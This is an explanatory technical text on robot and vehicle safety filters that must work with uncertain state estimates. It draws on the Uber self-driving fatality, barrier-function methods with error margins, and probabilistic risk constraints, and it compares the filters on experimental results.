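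In 2026, Hyundai recalled some 2025 and 2026 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles because their front-camera software could trigger the brakes unexpectedly. Consumer Reports (2026) lists 376 reports by late April, including four crashes in which another vehicle hit a Hyundai from behind, and four injuries. The remedy is a software update.

These figures come from complaints and manufacturers' records, so they depend on how many drivers report a problem. The Daimler total is about one report for every 720 trucks, but the number of false activations could be much higher. The counts also leave out the collisions the same systems prevented, so they don't show whether a less sensitive system would be safer overall.

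### Braking that came too late

Concern about false alarms led Uber to build a delay into the emergency braking of its self-driving test cars. On 18 March 2018, one of them killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was travelling at about 71 km/h when it first detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go:

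| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
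| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving across the road. When it kept a classification long enough to build a new track, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would have predicted a crossing only after tracking her consistently as one, because it did not initially predict that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk.

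The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but premise 1 failed because the software lost track of her sideways motion. Premise 2 failed because its model of how she would move was wrong. The effect was much the same as if the system had not detected her, because it predicted no path for her that crossed the car's until it was too late to stop.

Uber capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that the car needed about 41 m to stop within those limits, so its last chance to avoid the pedestrian by braking came a little over two seconds before the impact. At that moment, the software classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

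The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 22 m from Herzberg. It then suppressed braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. The car did not alert the operator when that second began, and she had been streaming a television show on her phone. When the second ended, the software began to slow the car only gradually, because Uber had programmed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

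Without the delay, braking within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 km/h. Braking at the full 7 m/s² from the start would have reduced it to about 28 km/h. The delay therefore affected the impact speed less than the preceding seconds of wrong predictions did, but the limits on braking also affected it.

The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre might be reasonable in a developmental system that still produced false alarms. It criticised Uber for combining this delay with a design that would not brake just to make a crash less severe. Uber's emergency logic checked for danger, as a safety filter does, but withheld its strongest response when the danger was greatest. A strict filter would have intervened while the car could still stop.

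The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had disabled because the system's radar might interfere with the test equipment. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, later recreated the crash with a standard Volvo and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Arizona suspended Uber's testing there eight days after the crash. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its own radars to a different frequency and left the Volvo system on. It also put a second operator back in each car. Uber changed the software to keep an object's track when its classification changes, allow for people crossing anywhere, and brake hard even when braking can only soften the impact. It also gradually removed the one-second delay. Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have started braking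 for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

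## Adding a margin for the largest possible error

In several of these accidents, an automatic system treated a wrong number as exact. If the designer knows how wrong the number can be, the filter can allow for it. Let ε be a limit that the estimation error never exceeds, such as 10 cm. The true state then lies within ε of the estimate, and the filter needs an action that is safe for every state in that region. This replaces the assumption that the estimate is exact with a weaker one, that the error never exceeds ε.

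### From an error bound to a tighter constraint

Dean and colleagues, whose simulated Segway left its safe set under an ordinary barrier filter, worked out how large the margin has to be. They named the result a measurement-robust CBF, or MR-CBF. The derivation starts by collecting the terms of the barrier condition into one function:

c(x, u) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)).

The constraint c(x, u) ≥ 0 must hold at the robot's true state x, but the filter can only calculate c(x̂, u) at the estimate x̂. The margin therefore depends on how much lower c can be at x than at x̂.

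Lipschitz constants answer it. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving its input by a distance r never changes its output by more than Kr. For the height of a road, K would be the steepest gradient. Let K_f, K_α and K_g be the constants of L_f h, α(h) and L_g h. Between the estimate and the true state, L_f h can change by at most K_f ε and α(h) by at most K_α ε. L_g h can change by at most K_g ε, but the condition multiplies it by the action, so that term can change by up to K_g ε‖u‖, where ‖u‖ is the size of the action. In the worst case all three changes reduce c, so the filter demands that much in advance:

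L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ ε(K_f + K_α + K_g‖u‖).

Any action that passes this test also satisfies the ordinary condition at the true state, so the robot stays in its original safe set by the ordinary theorem. When ε = 0, the test is the same as the ordinary condition.

The simplest case is a robot at distance x from a wall that sets its own velocity, so that ẋ = u, h = x and α(h) = h. Here L_f h is 0 and L_g h is 1 everywhere, so K_f and K_g are both zero. The remaining term, α(h) = x, changes by exactly as much as x does, so K_α = 1. The constraint becomes

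u ≥ −x̂ + ε.

The robot may approach the wall at a speed of at most x̂ − ε, and it comes to rest at an estimated distance ε. With ε = 10 cm, its true distance at rest is between 0 and 20 cm, so it never hits the wall but may stop 20 cm short of a place it could have reached.

The action term matters for the braking robot from earlier, where h = d − v²/4 and L_g h = −v/2, because the effect of braking on h depends on speed. Full braking at 2 m/s² adds v to the rate of change of h, so if the speed estimate is 0.05 m/s too high, the filter overestimates this effect by 0.05 m/s. Stronger actions magnify the error, so the margin grows with ‖u‖. Suppose the combined error in distance and speed is at most 0.05 and speeds stay below 1 m/s. Then K_f = 1, K_α ≈ 11.2 and K_g = 0.5, and at 1 m/s the filter starts to slow the robot 41 cm from the wall instead of 35 cm.

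In this example, the margin can also leave the condition without a solution. When the estimated speed is below 0.05 m/s, the robot might already be standing still, in which case braking would have no effect on h. The margin for error in the effect of braking is then larger than the benefit of braking, so the condition has a solution only if doing nothing would satisfy it. Dean and colleagues' general rule is that an MR-CBF for a robot with unlimited actuators needs either an action whose effect on h is large compared with the uncertainty in that effect, or enough room to be safe without acting. A valid CBF can fail this test if ε is large enough.

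Engineers can also use the rule in reverse to find the largest tolerable perception error at each state, then collect more training images where the tolerance is smallest.

In Dean and colleagues' simulation, the MR-CBF with ε = 0.2 kept the Segway safe both when they shifted the measured tilt by 0.2 and when a vision model supplied the estimate. With the vision model, the largest error was 0.201, slightly over the bound, so the theorem did not strictly cover that run. They also approximated the Lipschitz constants by taking the steepest slope between neighbouring points on a grid, which can miss a steeper slope in between.

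### A margin chosen without the bound

Nanayakkara and colleagues look at what a wrong estimate does to the motors. A filter is a rule k that turns a state into an action. With a wrong estimate, the robot applies k(x̂) when it should apply k(x). The difference, d, acts like a disturbance in the motors and can lower ḣ by at most ‖L_g h‖‖d‖. Their robust CBF, or R-CBF, therefore uses a margin that grows with ‖L_g h‖:

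L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ γ₁‖L_g h(x̂)‖ + γ₂‖L_g h(x̂)‖².

The designer chooses the positive numbers γ₁ and γ₂, and ε appears nowhere. If ‖d‖ is at most γ₁, the first margin term outweighs the disturbance and the robot stays in the original safe set. If ‖d‖ is larger, the squared term limits the damage, and the robot stays in an enlarged set where

h ≥ α⁻¹(−(‖d‖ − γ₁)²/4γ₂).

With γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.05, the robot that sets its own velocity stops at an estimated 10 cm from the wall. If the estimate is 20 cm too large, the true stopping point is 10 cm behind the wall's surface. The enlarged set extends 11 cm behind the surface, so the theorem holds even though the robot has hit the wall. This kind of guarantee is useful when the designer has left spare room outside the original set.

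The R-CBF has two advantages over the MR-CBF. It exists wherever an ordinary CBF does, provided the actuators have no limits, and it still pulls the robot back when the error is large. Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated an unstable one-dimensional system that started slightly outside its safe set. When the error exceeded a certain size, the state grew without limit under the MR-CBF but stayed bounded under the R-CBF.

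The designer still needs a bound on the error to know which of the two sets the filter protects. The designer also cannot simply make γ₁ and γ₂ very large, because the command then reacts more sharply to small changes in the estimate, which increases d. Large values also keep the robot out of space it could safely use. In a simulated corridor with an error of 0.1, a robot with both parameters set to 2 stayed near the centre and did not follow its intended path.

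In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) choose new values for the two parameters at every control step. Their R-CBF-QP filter samples 100 states within the current error bound, calculates how much its command would vary between them, and then selects the parameters that enlarge the safe set least. The design therefore depends on the error bound again, and a finite sample can miss the worst state.

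In an experiment, a tracked robot had to pass two obstacles on a raised concrete platform while estimating its position from a camera and inertial sensors. With no margin, the robot fell off the platform and tipped over after 24 seconds. A version whose margin depended only on h had worked in simulation, but the real robot violated the safety constraint because the margin did not grow with the position error. Fixed margins kept the robot safe but made it deviate from its reference path for 35.8 seconds. The R-CBF-QP also kept it safe and shortened the deviation to 16.6 seconds.

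### One action for every possible state

The MR-CBF can fail even when a safe action exists, because it adds up worst cases that cannot happen together. *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for a one-dimensional system with h = 1 − x². The estimated state is 1, and the true state could be anywhere from 0.95 to 1.05. The MR-CBF condition has no solution at this estimate, yet the action u = 2 satisfies the ordinary condition at every possible state. At 0.95, this action lowers the left-hand side of the condition by 0.37, but the other terms have 0.46 to spare. At 1.05, the other terms fall short by 0.10, but the action adds 0.43. The MR-CBF condition has to allow for both the reduction and the shortfall, although no single state has both.

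Tan and colleagues' own filter, the Duality CBF, treats L_g h and L_f h + α(h) as a pair for each possible state. These pairs form a shape, and an action is safe if it satisfies the condition at every point of that shape. Because the condition is linear in the two quantities, they can fill in the shape's hollows, as a rubber band stretched around it would, without ruling out any safe action. They then enclose the result in a polytope (a many-sided shape with flat faces) or an ellipsoid. Finally, they use duality, a standard technique, to replace the search for the worst point with an equivalent finite set of constraints that a solver can handle at each control step.

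In one of Tan and colleagues' simulations, the MR-CBF had no solution once the error exceeded 0.1, while the Duality CBF kept h non-negative at every error they tried. The safety proof assumes that the filter finds a solution at every step. They leave open whether a robot that has a solution now will still have one later, so premise 4, that a safe action is always available, remains an assumption.

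*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) applies the same idea to the Hamilton-Jacobi value function V. Its filter allows an action if V would stay non-negative from every possible state, and otherwise picks the action with the best worst case. The set of possible states comes partly from neural network verification, which computes guaranteed limits on a network's output when each input value may change by up to a stated amount. In a simulation, an aircraft used a camera to steer along a runway while an attacker subtly altered the images. The aircraft left the runway without a filter but stayed on it with GUARDIAN, whose calculation took 32 milliseconds per step.

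GUARDIAN's proof covers systems with one control input, and it requires a single direction of control that helps in every possible state near the boundary. A runway edge meets the second requirement because steering away from it helps whatever the aircraft's exact position, but an obstacle in the middle of a robot's path does not. Suppose a robot is driving at a pillar and its sideways position is uncertain by 10 cm. Steering left takes it clear if it is left of the pillar's centre, but takes it across the front of the pillar if it is right of the centre. No steering command increases the clearance in both cases, so a filter that has to satisfy both can only slow the robot down. The robot may then hesitate in front of a pillar that it could have passed on either side.

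### Known estimators and limited brakes

An observer-based filter derives its error bound from the estimator's own equations. An observer is an estimator that runs a copy of the robot's motion model and corrects it with each measurement. For the robot with ẋ = u and a sensor reading y, a simple observer is

dx̂/dt = u + r(y − x̂),

where r sets how quickly the estimate moves towards the reading. If the sensor noise never exceeds n, the error after t seconds is at most e₀e^(−rt) + n(1 − e^(−rt)), where e₀ is the initial error. With an initial error of 20 cm, noise of up to 2 cm and r = 2 per second, the bound falls to 4.4 cm after one second and approaches 2 cm after that. The filter can shrink its margin at the same rate.

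Devansh Agrawal and Dimitra Panagou proved safety for filters with observers of this kind. Nanayakkara and colleagues explain that the proof covers observers whose error stays small when the disturbances are small, and that extending it to other observers with bounded error requires stricter assumptions about the robot. Tan and colleagues object to one of these assumptions, that the effect of the action on h never changes sign, which is false when a robot steers around a pillar. The approach also needs known equations for the estimator's error, and these are not usually available for a neural network that reads camera images.

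A margin is also useless if it requires more braking than the robot has. To address this, van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, simulate a fallback, much as a predictive filter does. They start from the current estimate, simulate a backup controller that respects the actuator limits, and surround the simulated path with a tube wide enough to contain the true path. The whole tube must be safe and must end in a small backup set where the same controller can keep the robot indefinitely. If the initial estimate meets these conditions, a safe action within the actuator limits always exists.

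The tube has to widen along the path because the simulation cannot use measurements that the robot has not yet taken. In the most general bound, the tube's radius grows by a factor of e^((F + Gū)τ) over τ seconds, where F and G are Lipschitz constants of the robot's motion model and ū is the largest backup action. For the braking robot, F is 1 and G is 0, so an error of 0.05 grows to 0.08 during a half-second stop. If a vehicle with the same constants took three seconds to stop, the error would grow to 1.0. Some systems allow tighter bounds. The analysis assumes an exact motion model.

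### Collisions, hesitation and computing time

Nicholas Rober, Yixuan Jia and Jonathan How compared most of these filters in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (August 2026). They expected robots to collide as errors grow if the filter evaluates the condition at the estimate and adds a margin, and to hesitate if the filter covers every possible state. They designed two filters to avoid both problems.

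The drift-measurement-robust CBF, or DMR-CBF, uses the worst case for the terms that do not involve the action and the estimate for the term that does:

min over s of [L_f h(s) + α(h(s))] + L_g h(x̂)u ≥ 0,

where s ranges over all possible true states. In front of the pillar, this filter allows for the robot being closer or faster than it seems, but trusts the estimate about which side it is on. That trust leaves a gap in the proof. After choosing an action, the filter can therefore calculate how much less that action might achieve at some other possible state than at the estimate. If the left-hand side of the constraint is at least as large as this shortfall, the action satisfies the barrier condition at every possible state. If not, the filter has no guarantee for that step. The paper does not report how often the check succeeded.

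The neural measurement-robust CBF, or NMR-CBF, replaces the minimisation with a margin that a small neural network calculates from the estimate and the error bound. The team first trained the network to copy the DMR-CBF's margin, then trained it further on simulated runs, penalising unsafe states, departures from the desired action and unnecessarily large margins.

The hardest simulated test used a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, whose model has 12 state variables. It had to fly past an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 m while keeping within limits on tilt and height. The team ran each filter 1,000 times at each error level, adding a fixed random error within the stated bound to the estimate in each run. The results for ε = 0.30, where the position error could exceed the obstacle's radius, were:

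| Filter | Collisions | Timeouts | Mean time to goal | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 0% | 4.33 s | 0.01 ms |
| Ordinary CBF | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| R-CBF, γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 | 15.5% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.51 ms |
| R-CBF, γ₁ = γ₂ = 1.0 | 3.8% | 0% | 4.54 s | 0.59 ms |
| R-CBF-QP | 15.7% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
| Duality CBF | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| DMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
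| NMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

The R-CBF-QP adapts to the error bound, yet it performed barely better than the ordinary filter. This is consistent with its theoretical guarantee, which covers only an enlarged set when errors are large. At ε = 0.10, none of the robust filters allowed a collision, and the ordinary CBF collided in only 0.1% of runs. The Duality CBF was safe at both error levels. In these runs, its hesitation caused few timeouts, 3.0% at the smaller error and 2.0% at the larger. Its computing time of 45 milliseconds per step is a bigger obstacle, because it allows only about 22 updates a second.

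Hesitation was a bigger problem in a simpler test, where a point moving on a plane had 20 seconds to get past the same obstacle. The Duality CBF reached the goal slowly and sometimes ran out of time. GUARDIAN ran out of time more often and also collided, though its proof does not apply to this task. The quadrotor test did not include GUARDIAN because it cannot handle 12 state variables. The comparison also left out the MR-CBF, the oldest of these filters.

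Even with no collisions in 1,000 trials, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The conditions also favoured the new filters, because the error never exceeded the bound the team had given them. The NMR-CBF had a further advantage because it was trained with the same kind of fixed random offset.

The team then tested the ordinary CBF and the NMR-CBF on a Unitree Go2, the four-legged robot whose odometry undercounted distance by up to 18%. They gave the robot the obstacles' positions relative to itself at the start, and it had to walk past two of them using only its own odometry. They also shifted its sideways position estimate by 15 cm, in addition to the natural drift. They ran ten trials with each filter, from evenly spaced starting positions. The robot collided in three trials with the ordinary CBF, once with the first obstacle and twice with the second, and was safe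 in all ten with the NMR-CBF.

The robot's paths show why it collided. In a trial that started on the left, the shifted estimate was on the opposite side of the first obstacle from the robot, so the filter corrected too little. In one that started on the right, the robot had walked further than its odometry indicated, so it reached the second obstacle before its estimated position did. But each filter had only ten trials. If the two filters were equally safe, all three collisions would still occur with the ordinary CBF about one time in ten.

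### Where the bound comes from

The team knew the Go2's estimation error unusually well because they had measured the drift in earlier test runs and added the 15 cm shift themselves. They set the filter's bound to cover both. A warehouse robot has no motion-capture system to measure the error in its estimate, so its designer has to find the bound another way.

The observer's error bound depends on the assumed limit on sensor noise. If the designer assumes at most 2 cm of error but the sensor has a constant bias of 10 cm, the estimate settles 10 cm from the true value while the calculated bound falls towards 2 cm. The filter then reduces its margin even though it needs a larger one.

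GUARDIAN uses neural network verification to calculate a limit on how far the estimate can move when the input changes slightly. This limit does not account for any error in the estimate before the change. Rober and colleagues cover that error with a separate limit, which they assume the designer has found by testing the network after training. An unfamiliar runway could cause an error larger than this second limit, even without an attacker.

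The theorem requires the bound to hold at every moment, but Daş and colleagues use a 95% confidence interval based on the position estimator's estimate of its own uncertainty. Even if that uncertainty estimate is accurate, the true position lies outside the interval 5% of the time. In a control loop that runs 50 times a second, that is an average of 2.5 steps per second, though these steps would tend to come in clusters.

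Dean and colleagues bound the error of a learned estimator using the amount of training data near the current state. Their bound has the form Lr + σ/√N, where N is the number of training examples within distance r of that state, L reflects how quickly the relation between images and states varies, and σ reflects the noise in the training labels. For a simple averaging method, they show that a bound of this form holds with high probability at any one state, but they note that extending the result to all states at once is difficult. Designers can also fit a bound to recorded errors, though such a bound has a stated failure rate and is not absolute.

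If the error exceeds the bound, the MR-CBF's theorem gives no guarantee. In the simplest example, the robot overshoots by the excess: with a margin of 10 cm and an error of 15 cm, it would stop 5 cm behind the wall's surface. If a designer assumes that odometry undercounts distance by at most 18%, the margin must be 36 cm for a wall that starts 2 m away and 1.8 m for one that starts 10 m away. If the undercount is really 20%, the robot would stop 5 cm behind the nearer wall's surface and 25 cm behind the farther one's. A larger bound would prevent this, but a robot that kept even 1.8 m from everything could not enter an ordinary corridor.

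Even with a correct bound, the NMR-CBF would lack a proof of safety. The DMR-CBF's margin always covers the worst case for the terms that do not involve the action, because the filter calculates that worst case at every step. The NMR-CBF's network only approximates it, and nothing prevents its output from being too small. The second stage of training shrinks the margin wherever the simulated runs had room to spare, which makes the filter faster but the margin less likely to cover the worst case. In a situation unlike those runs, the margin could be too small, and the network's output would not show it.

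A designer could recover part of the guarantee by applying the DMR-CBF's check to the network's actions, since the inequality behind the check holds for any action. The robot would then need a fallback for steps where the check fails. It would also have to run the minimisation that the network was meant to replace, and on the quadrotor the DMR-CBF took four times as long per step as the NMR-CBF.

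## Limiting the probability of harm instead of ruling it out

A worst-case margin works only if the error has a maximum. Gaussian noise has no maximum, because errors of any size are possible, though large ones are rare. A filter that had to guard against all of them could not let the robot go anywhere near a wall.

The designer can instead accept a small risk, such as a 1% chance that the robot is in an unsafe state. To enforce that limit, the filter needs a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible true states given the measurements so far.

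### From a belief to a margin

Many robots already compute a belief. A Kalman filter represents it by a mean, which serves as the state estimate, and a covariance, which describes the spread of likely errors. For a single distance, the covariance is σ², the square of the standard deviation. As the robot moves, the filter shifts the mean according to the motion model and increases σ, because motion is never perfectly predictable. When a sensor reading arrives, the filter moves the mean towards the reading and reduces σ. If the prediction and the reading each have a standard deviation of 14 cm, the new mean lies halfway between them and σ falls to 10 cm.

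A Kalman filter always represents the robot's belief about its state as a single bell curve, while a particle filter can represent other shapes, such as two peaks when the robot could be in either of two identical corridors. A particle filter keeps thousands of guesses at the state, called particles, and moves each one according to the motion model with some random variation. When a reading arrives, the filter draws a new set of particles from the old ones, favouring those that fit the reading well.

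A chance constraint turns the belief into a margin. Suppose the robot's true distance from a wall must be positive with probability at least 1 − δ. If the error is Gaussian, this is the same as requiring

d̂ − zσ ≥ 0,

where d̂ is the estimated distance and z is the number of standard deviations by which the estimate is too long with probability δ. For δ = 1%, z is 2.33, so a σ of 0.10 m requires a margin of 0.233 m. The margin grows when the sensors deteriorate and shrinks when they recover.

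This calculation depends on σ being correct. If the true σ is 0.20 m, the same margin covers only 1.16 standard deviations, and the chance of a violation is about 12%, although the filter would still calculate it as 1%.

### A barrier function of the belief

Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, build this margin into a barrier filter. Their barrier is a function of the belief instead of the state. For a flat wall it is

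h_b(μ, Σ) = aᵀμ − b − z√(aᵀΣa),

where μ is the mean, Σ is the covariance, and a and b give the wall's direction and position. The first two terms are the estimated distance from the wall, and the square root is the standard deviation of that distance. The belief is in the safe set when h_b is zero or positive, which means that the estimated probability of being past the wall is at most δ.

Between measurements, the belief changes predictably:

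μ̇ = f(μ) + g(μ)u and Σ̇ = AΣ + ΣAᵀ + Q.

Here A describes how small errors in the state grow or shrink as the robot moves, and Q is the assumed noise in its motion. These equations have no random terms, so the ordinary barrier theorem applies to the belief. The filter picks the action closest to the nominal action, subject to ḣ_b ≥ −h_b. A drone with 12 state variables has a belief with 90 variables, but the filter optimises only over the drone's four inputs, so the calculation stays fast.

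A measurement changes the belief abruptly. It reduces the covariance, which raises h_b, but it can also move the mean towards the wall. In an example from Vahs and colleagues, the limit on the estimated risk is 1%, the standard deviation before the reading is 0.55 m and the sensor noise is 0.32 m. If the belief is at the boundary of its safe set, the next reading has a 9% chance of pushing it out. The robot may still be safe, but the estimated risk stays above 1% until the filter brings it back down. The designer can make such jumps as rare as they want by adding a margin.

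In 100 simulated runs past a round obstacle, the filter had no collisions with this additional margin and one without it. A planner that enforced the same chance constraint over a longer horizon had three collisions, because its optimisation sometimes had no solution and the team then had to relax the constraint. The planner reached the goal sooner, in an average of 3.4 seconds compared with 4.2 for the filter, but it needed 350 milliseconds per step compared with the filter's 1.7.

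The team then flew a small quadrotor along a U-shaped corridor whose three segments had different sensor noise and update rates. With a 5% risk limit, the belief filter avoided collisions in all 20 runs, while an ordinary barrier filter that used only the mean state estimate did not keep the drone safe. Under the belief filter, the drone never took the narrow gap on one side of an obstacle. It stopped and edged round the other side, which took 5 to 10 seconds. Twenty runs without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate as high as 14%. The test also favoured the filter, because the team had added the Gaussian noise to accurate position data and so knew its size.

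In another test, the drone measured only its velocity, so its position estimate drifted. A fan blew on it while a person tried to steer it out of a box-shaped safe region. As the uncertainty grew, the filter kept the estimated position closer to the centre of the box, and the drone stayed inside. A fixed margin would have had to be as large throughout the flight as the margin needed at the end.

### Risk at an instant and risk over a task

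These limits apply at each instant, so the risk over a whole run can be much higher. If a robot took an independent 1% risk at each of 100 steps, its chance of at least one violation would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A filter running 50 times a second takes 100 steps in two seconds. Real errors usually persist from one step to the next, which lowers the chance of a violation during the run. If the same 1% of runs were unsafe at every step, that chance would stay at 1%. But the limits also allow it to reach 100%, because a different 1% of runs could fail at each of the 100 steps.

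*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) has the same limitation. It extends the Hamilton-Jacobi game to beliefs by letting the adversary choose unexpected measurements within a bound. The resulting filters nearly eliminated collisions in simulation, but the paper proves safety only at each instant and leaves safety over the whole trajectory as an open problem.

In *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) obtain a guarantee for a whole task by splitting it into the intervals between measurements. Within each interval, their filter records the lowest value of h that each particle has reached. It then applies the barrier condition separately to the particles whose lowest values are highest. With 1,000 particles and a 1% limit, it must keep 991 of them safe. Conformal prediction, which turns a set of samples into a bound that holds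 with a stated probability, implies that the true state stays safe throughout the interval with probability at least 99%.

Over M intervals, the guaranteed probability of safety is (1 − δ)ᴹ. To limit the total risk to δ_total, the designer therefore needs δ = 1 − (1 − δ_total)^(1/M) in each interval. For a total risk of 1% over 50 measurements, that is 0.02%, which takes about 5,000 particles and lets the filter ignore none of them. (The paper prints the formula as 1 − δ_total^(1/M). Used literally, that would allow 8.8% per interval and guarantee only a 1% chance of safety.)

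The proof assumes that the filter always finds a solution, that the particles are independent samples from the true belief, and that a measurement never makes a safe belief unsafe. The 2023 work on the Kalman filter calculates the risk of that last event, which was up to 9% in its example. The 2026 team did not observe it in their tests. Their simulations also used looser limits than a real task would need, 1% per interval in two settings and 10% in a third. Over 50 measurements, the 1% limit guarantees only a 61% chance of safety and the 10% limit only a 0.5% chance, though the robot did far better in practice.

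Lin and Egerstedt (2026), in *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation*, instead bound the total risk before the robot moves. At each step, their filter requires

E[h_next] − β·SD[h_next] ≥ αE[h_now],

where E is the expected value given the measurements, SD is the standard deviation and α is at most 1. The multiplier β increases as the robot approaches an obstacle, so uncertainty has little effect in open space. For the bound, they choose a threshold and add two probabilities: that the estimate of h ever falls below the threshold, and that the true h is ever lower than its estimate by more than the threshold. If neither happens, h stays positive.

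In 500 simulated trips through a corridor with 11 obstacles, Lin and Egerstedt's filter avoided collisions in 99.0% of runs and always reached the goal. Without the uncertainty term, it was safe in only 69.0%. Another filter, which put a chance constraint on the change in h from one step to the next, was safe in 95.8% of runs but reached the goal in only 12.6%, because it kept its full margin even far from obstacles. When the software also had to estimate which obstacle surface was closest, the chance-constrained filter was safe in 75.8% of runs, compared with 95.6% for Lin and Egerstedt's. Constraining the change in h protects poorly against estimation error because the same error affects h at both steps and largely cancels.

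The theoretical bound does not depend on β, so it would be the same with no uncertainty margin. The theorem therefore does not explain the difference between 69% and 99%, which is an experimental result.

### Moving to reduce uncertainty

A robot cannot do some tasks safely until it has more information. If its position is uncertain by a metre, it has no safe way through an 80 cm gap, and a safety filter can only hold it back. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova therefore add a controller that moves the robot to places where its sensors can gather more information.

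The measure of uncertainty is the radius around the belief's mean that contains the true position with a chosen probability, such as 99%. A network trained by reinforcement learning in simulation scores each belief by how far it is from being precise enough. A simple reference controller steers the robot toward the goal as if the mean were its true position. Among the actions expected to lower the score by a set amount, the information-gathering controller picks the one closest to the reference controller's action. The safety filter then checks the chosen action.

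One test put the robot on a line, at an unknown point up to 10 m either side of the goal. Its sensor was most accurate at the edge of the unsafe region, so it had to approach the danger to find out where it was. In the other, the robot moved on a plane and measured only its distance from an antenna. The team compared their controller with two solvers for constrained POMDPs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a planning problem in which the robot has to act on a belief. These solvers search through possible actions and readings for a plan with a high expected reward and a limited expected cost. Each controller had 100 runs per test, and success meant reaching the goal without entering the unsafe region:

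| Controller | Line: safe | Line: success | Antenna: safe | Antenna: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 100% | 51% | 37% | 33% |
| Reference and safety filter | 100% | 51% | 98% | 5% |
| Reference and information gathering | 3% | 3% | 41% | 40% |
| All three | 100% | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| CPOMCPOW solver, 0.1 s steps | 86% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| CPFT-DPW solver, 0.1 s steps | 79% | 56% | 99% | 0% |

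In the antenna test, adding the safety filter alone made the robot safe but cut its success rate from 33% to 5%, because the robot was too uncertain to approach the goal. Information gathering without the filter was dangerous, especially on the line, where the best readings were next to the unsafe region. On the line, one-second planning steps helped the solvers look far enough ahead for the robot to reach the goal more often, but it also entered the unsafe region more often.

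The comparison was not entirely even because the solvers limited an expected cost instead of a probability. They also planned from scratch, whereas the team had trained the information-gathering controller in each environment beforehand.

In a third simulation, the robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls. When the team let it put off gathering information, its average path shortened from 7.1 m to 4.2 m, but the share of safe runs fell from 97% to 88%. The robot could also get stuck when the safety filter blocked the direction in which the other controllers were steering it. In the case the team describes, it got free by switching, after a second without progress, to the action expected to provide the most information.

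The hardware version used a platform floating on air bearings to represent a spacecraft robot whose cameras have failed. It detected impacts with an inertial sensor and estimated its velocity from motion-capture data with added noise. In one run, it had to reach a repair station through a narrow corridor. It first bumped the top wall, which narrowed the belief enough for it to enter the corridor. It then bumped another wall to confirm that it had arrived. The filter ran 50 times a second with 8,000 particles. The experiment shows that the method works in real time, but the team describes only individual runs and gives no failure rate.

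### Counting severity as well as probability

A chance constraint treats a gentle bump and a violent collision as equally bad. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, also accounts for how bad the worst cases are. At a level of 5%, it is the average value of h over the worst 5% of cases. If that average is at least zero, the probability of a violation is at most 5%, so a limit on CVaR is stricter than the corresponding chance constraint.

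For the robot that brakes at 2 m/s², with h = d − v²/4, a negative h means it will hit the wall at a speed of 2√(−h) even under full braking. Suppose 4 of 100 particles have h = −0.01, an impact at 0.2 m/s, and the next worst has h = 0.20. At the 5% level, the chance constraint and the CVaR constraint both allow this, with a CVaR of 0.032. If the four particles instead have h = −0.25, an impact at 1 m/s, the chance constraint still allows it, but CVaR falls to −0.16 and the CVaR constraint forbids it.

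Here h is a good measure of severity because −h is proportional to the impact energy. If h were only the distance from a staircase, CVaR would measure how far past the edge the robot might be, which indicates little about the harm. For a Gaussian belief, CVaR only increases the margin, from 0.233 m to 0.267 m at the 1% level when σ is 0.10 m.

In *Risk-aware Control for Robots with Non-Gaussian Belief Spaces*, Vahs and Tumova (2023) use CVaR with a particle filter. They found that averaging the worst particles tends to underestimate the danger, because a small sample often misses the rarest cases. With 100 particles, the average was too optimistic every time. They replaced it with a lower bound that holds with a chosen probability. This bound was never too optimistic in their tests, but it was sometimes very cautious.

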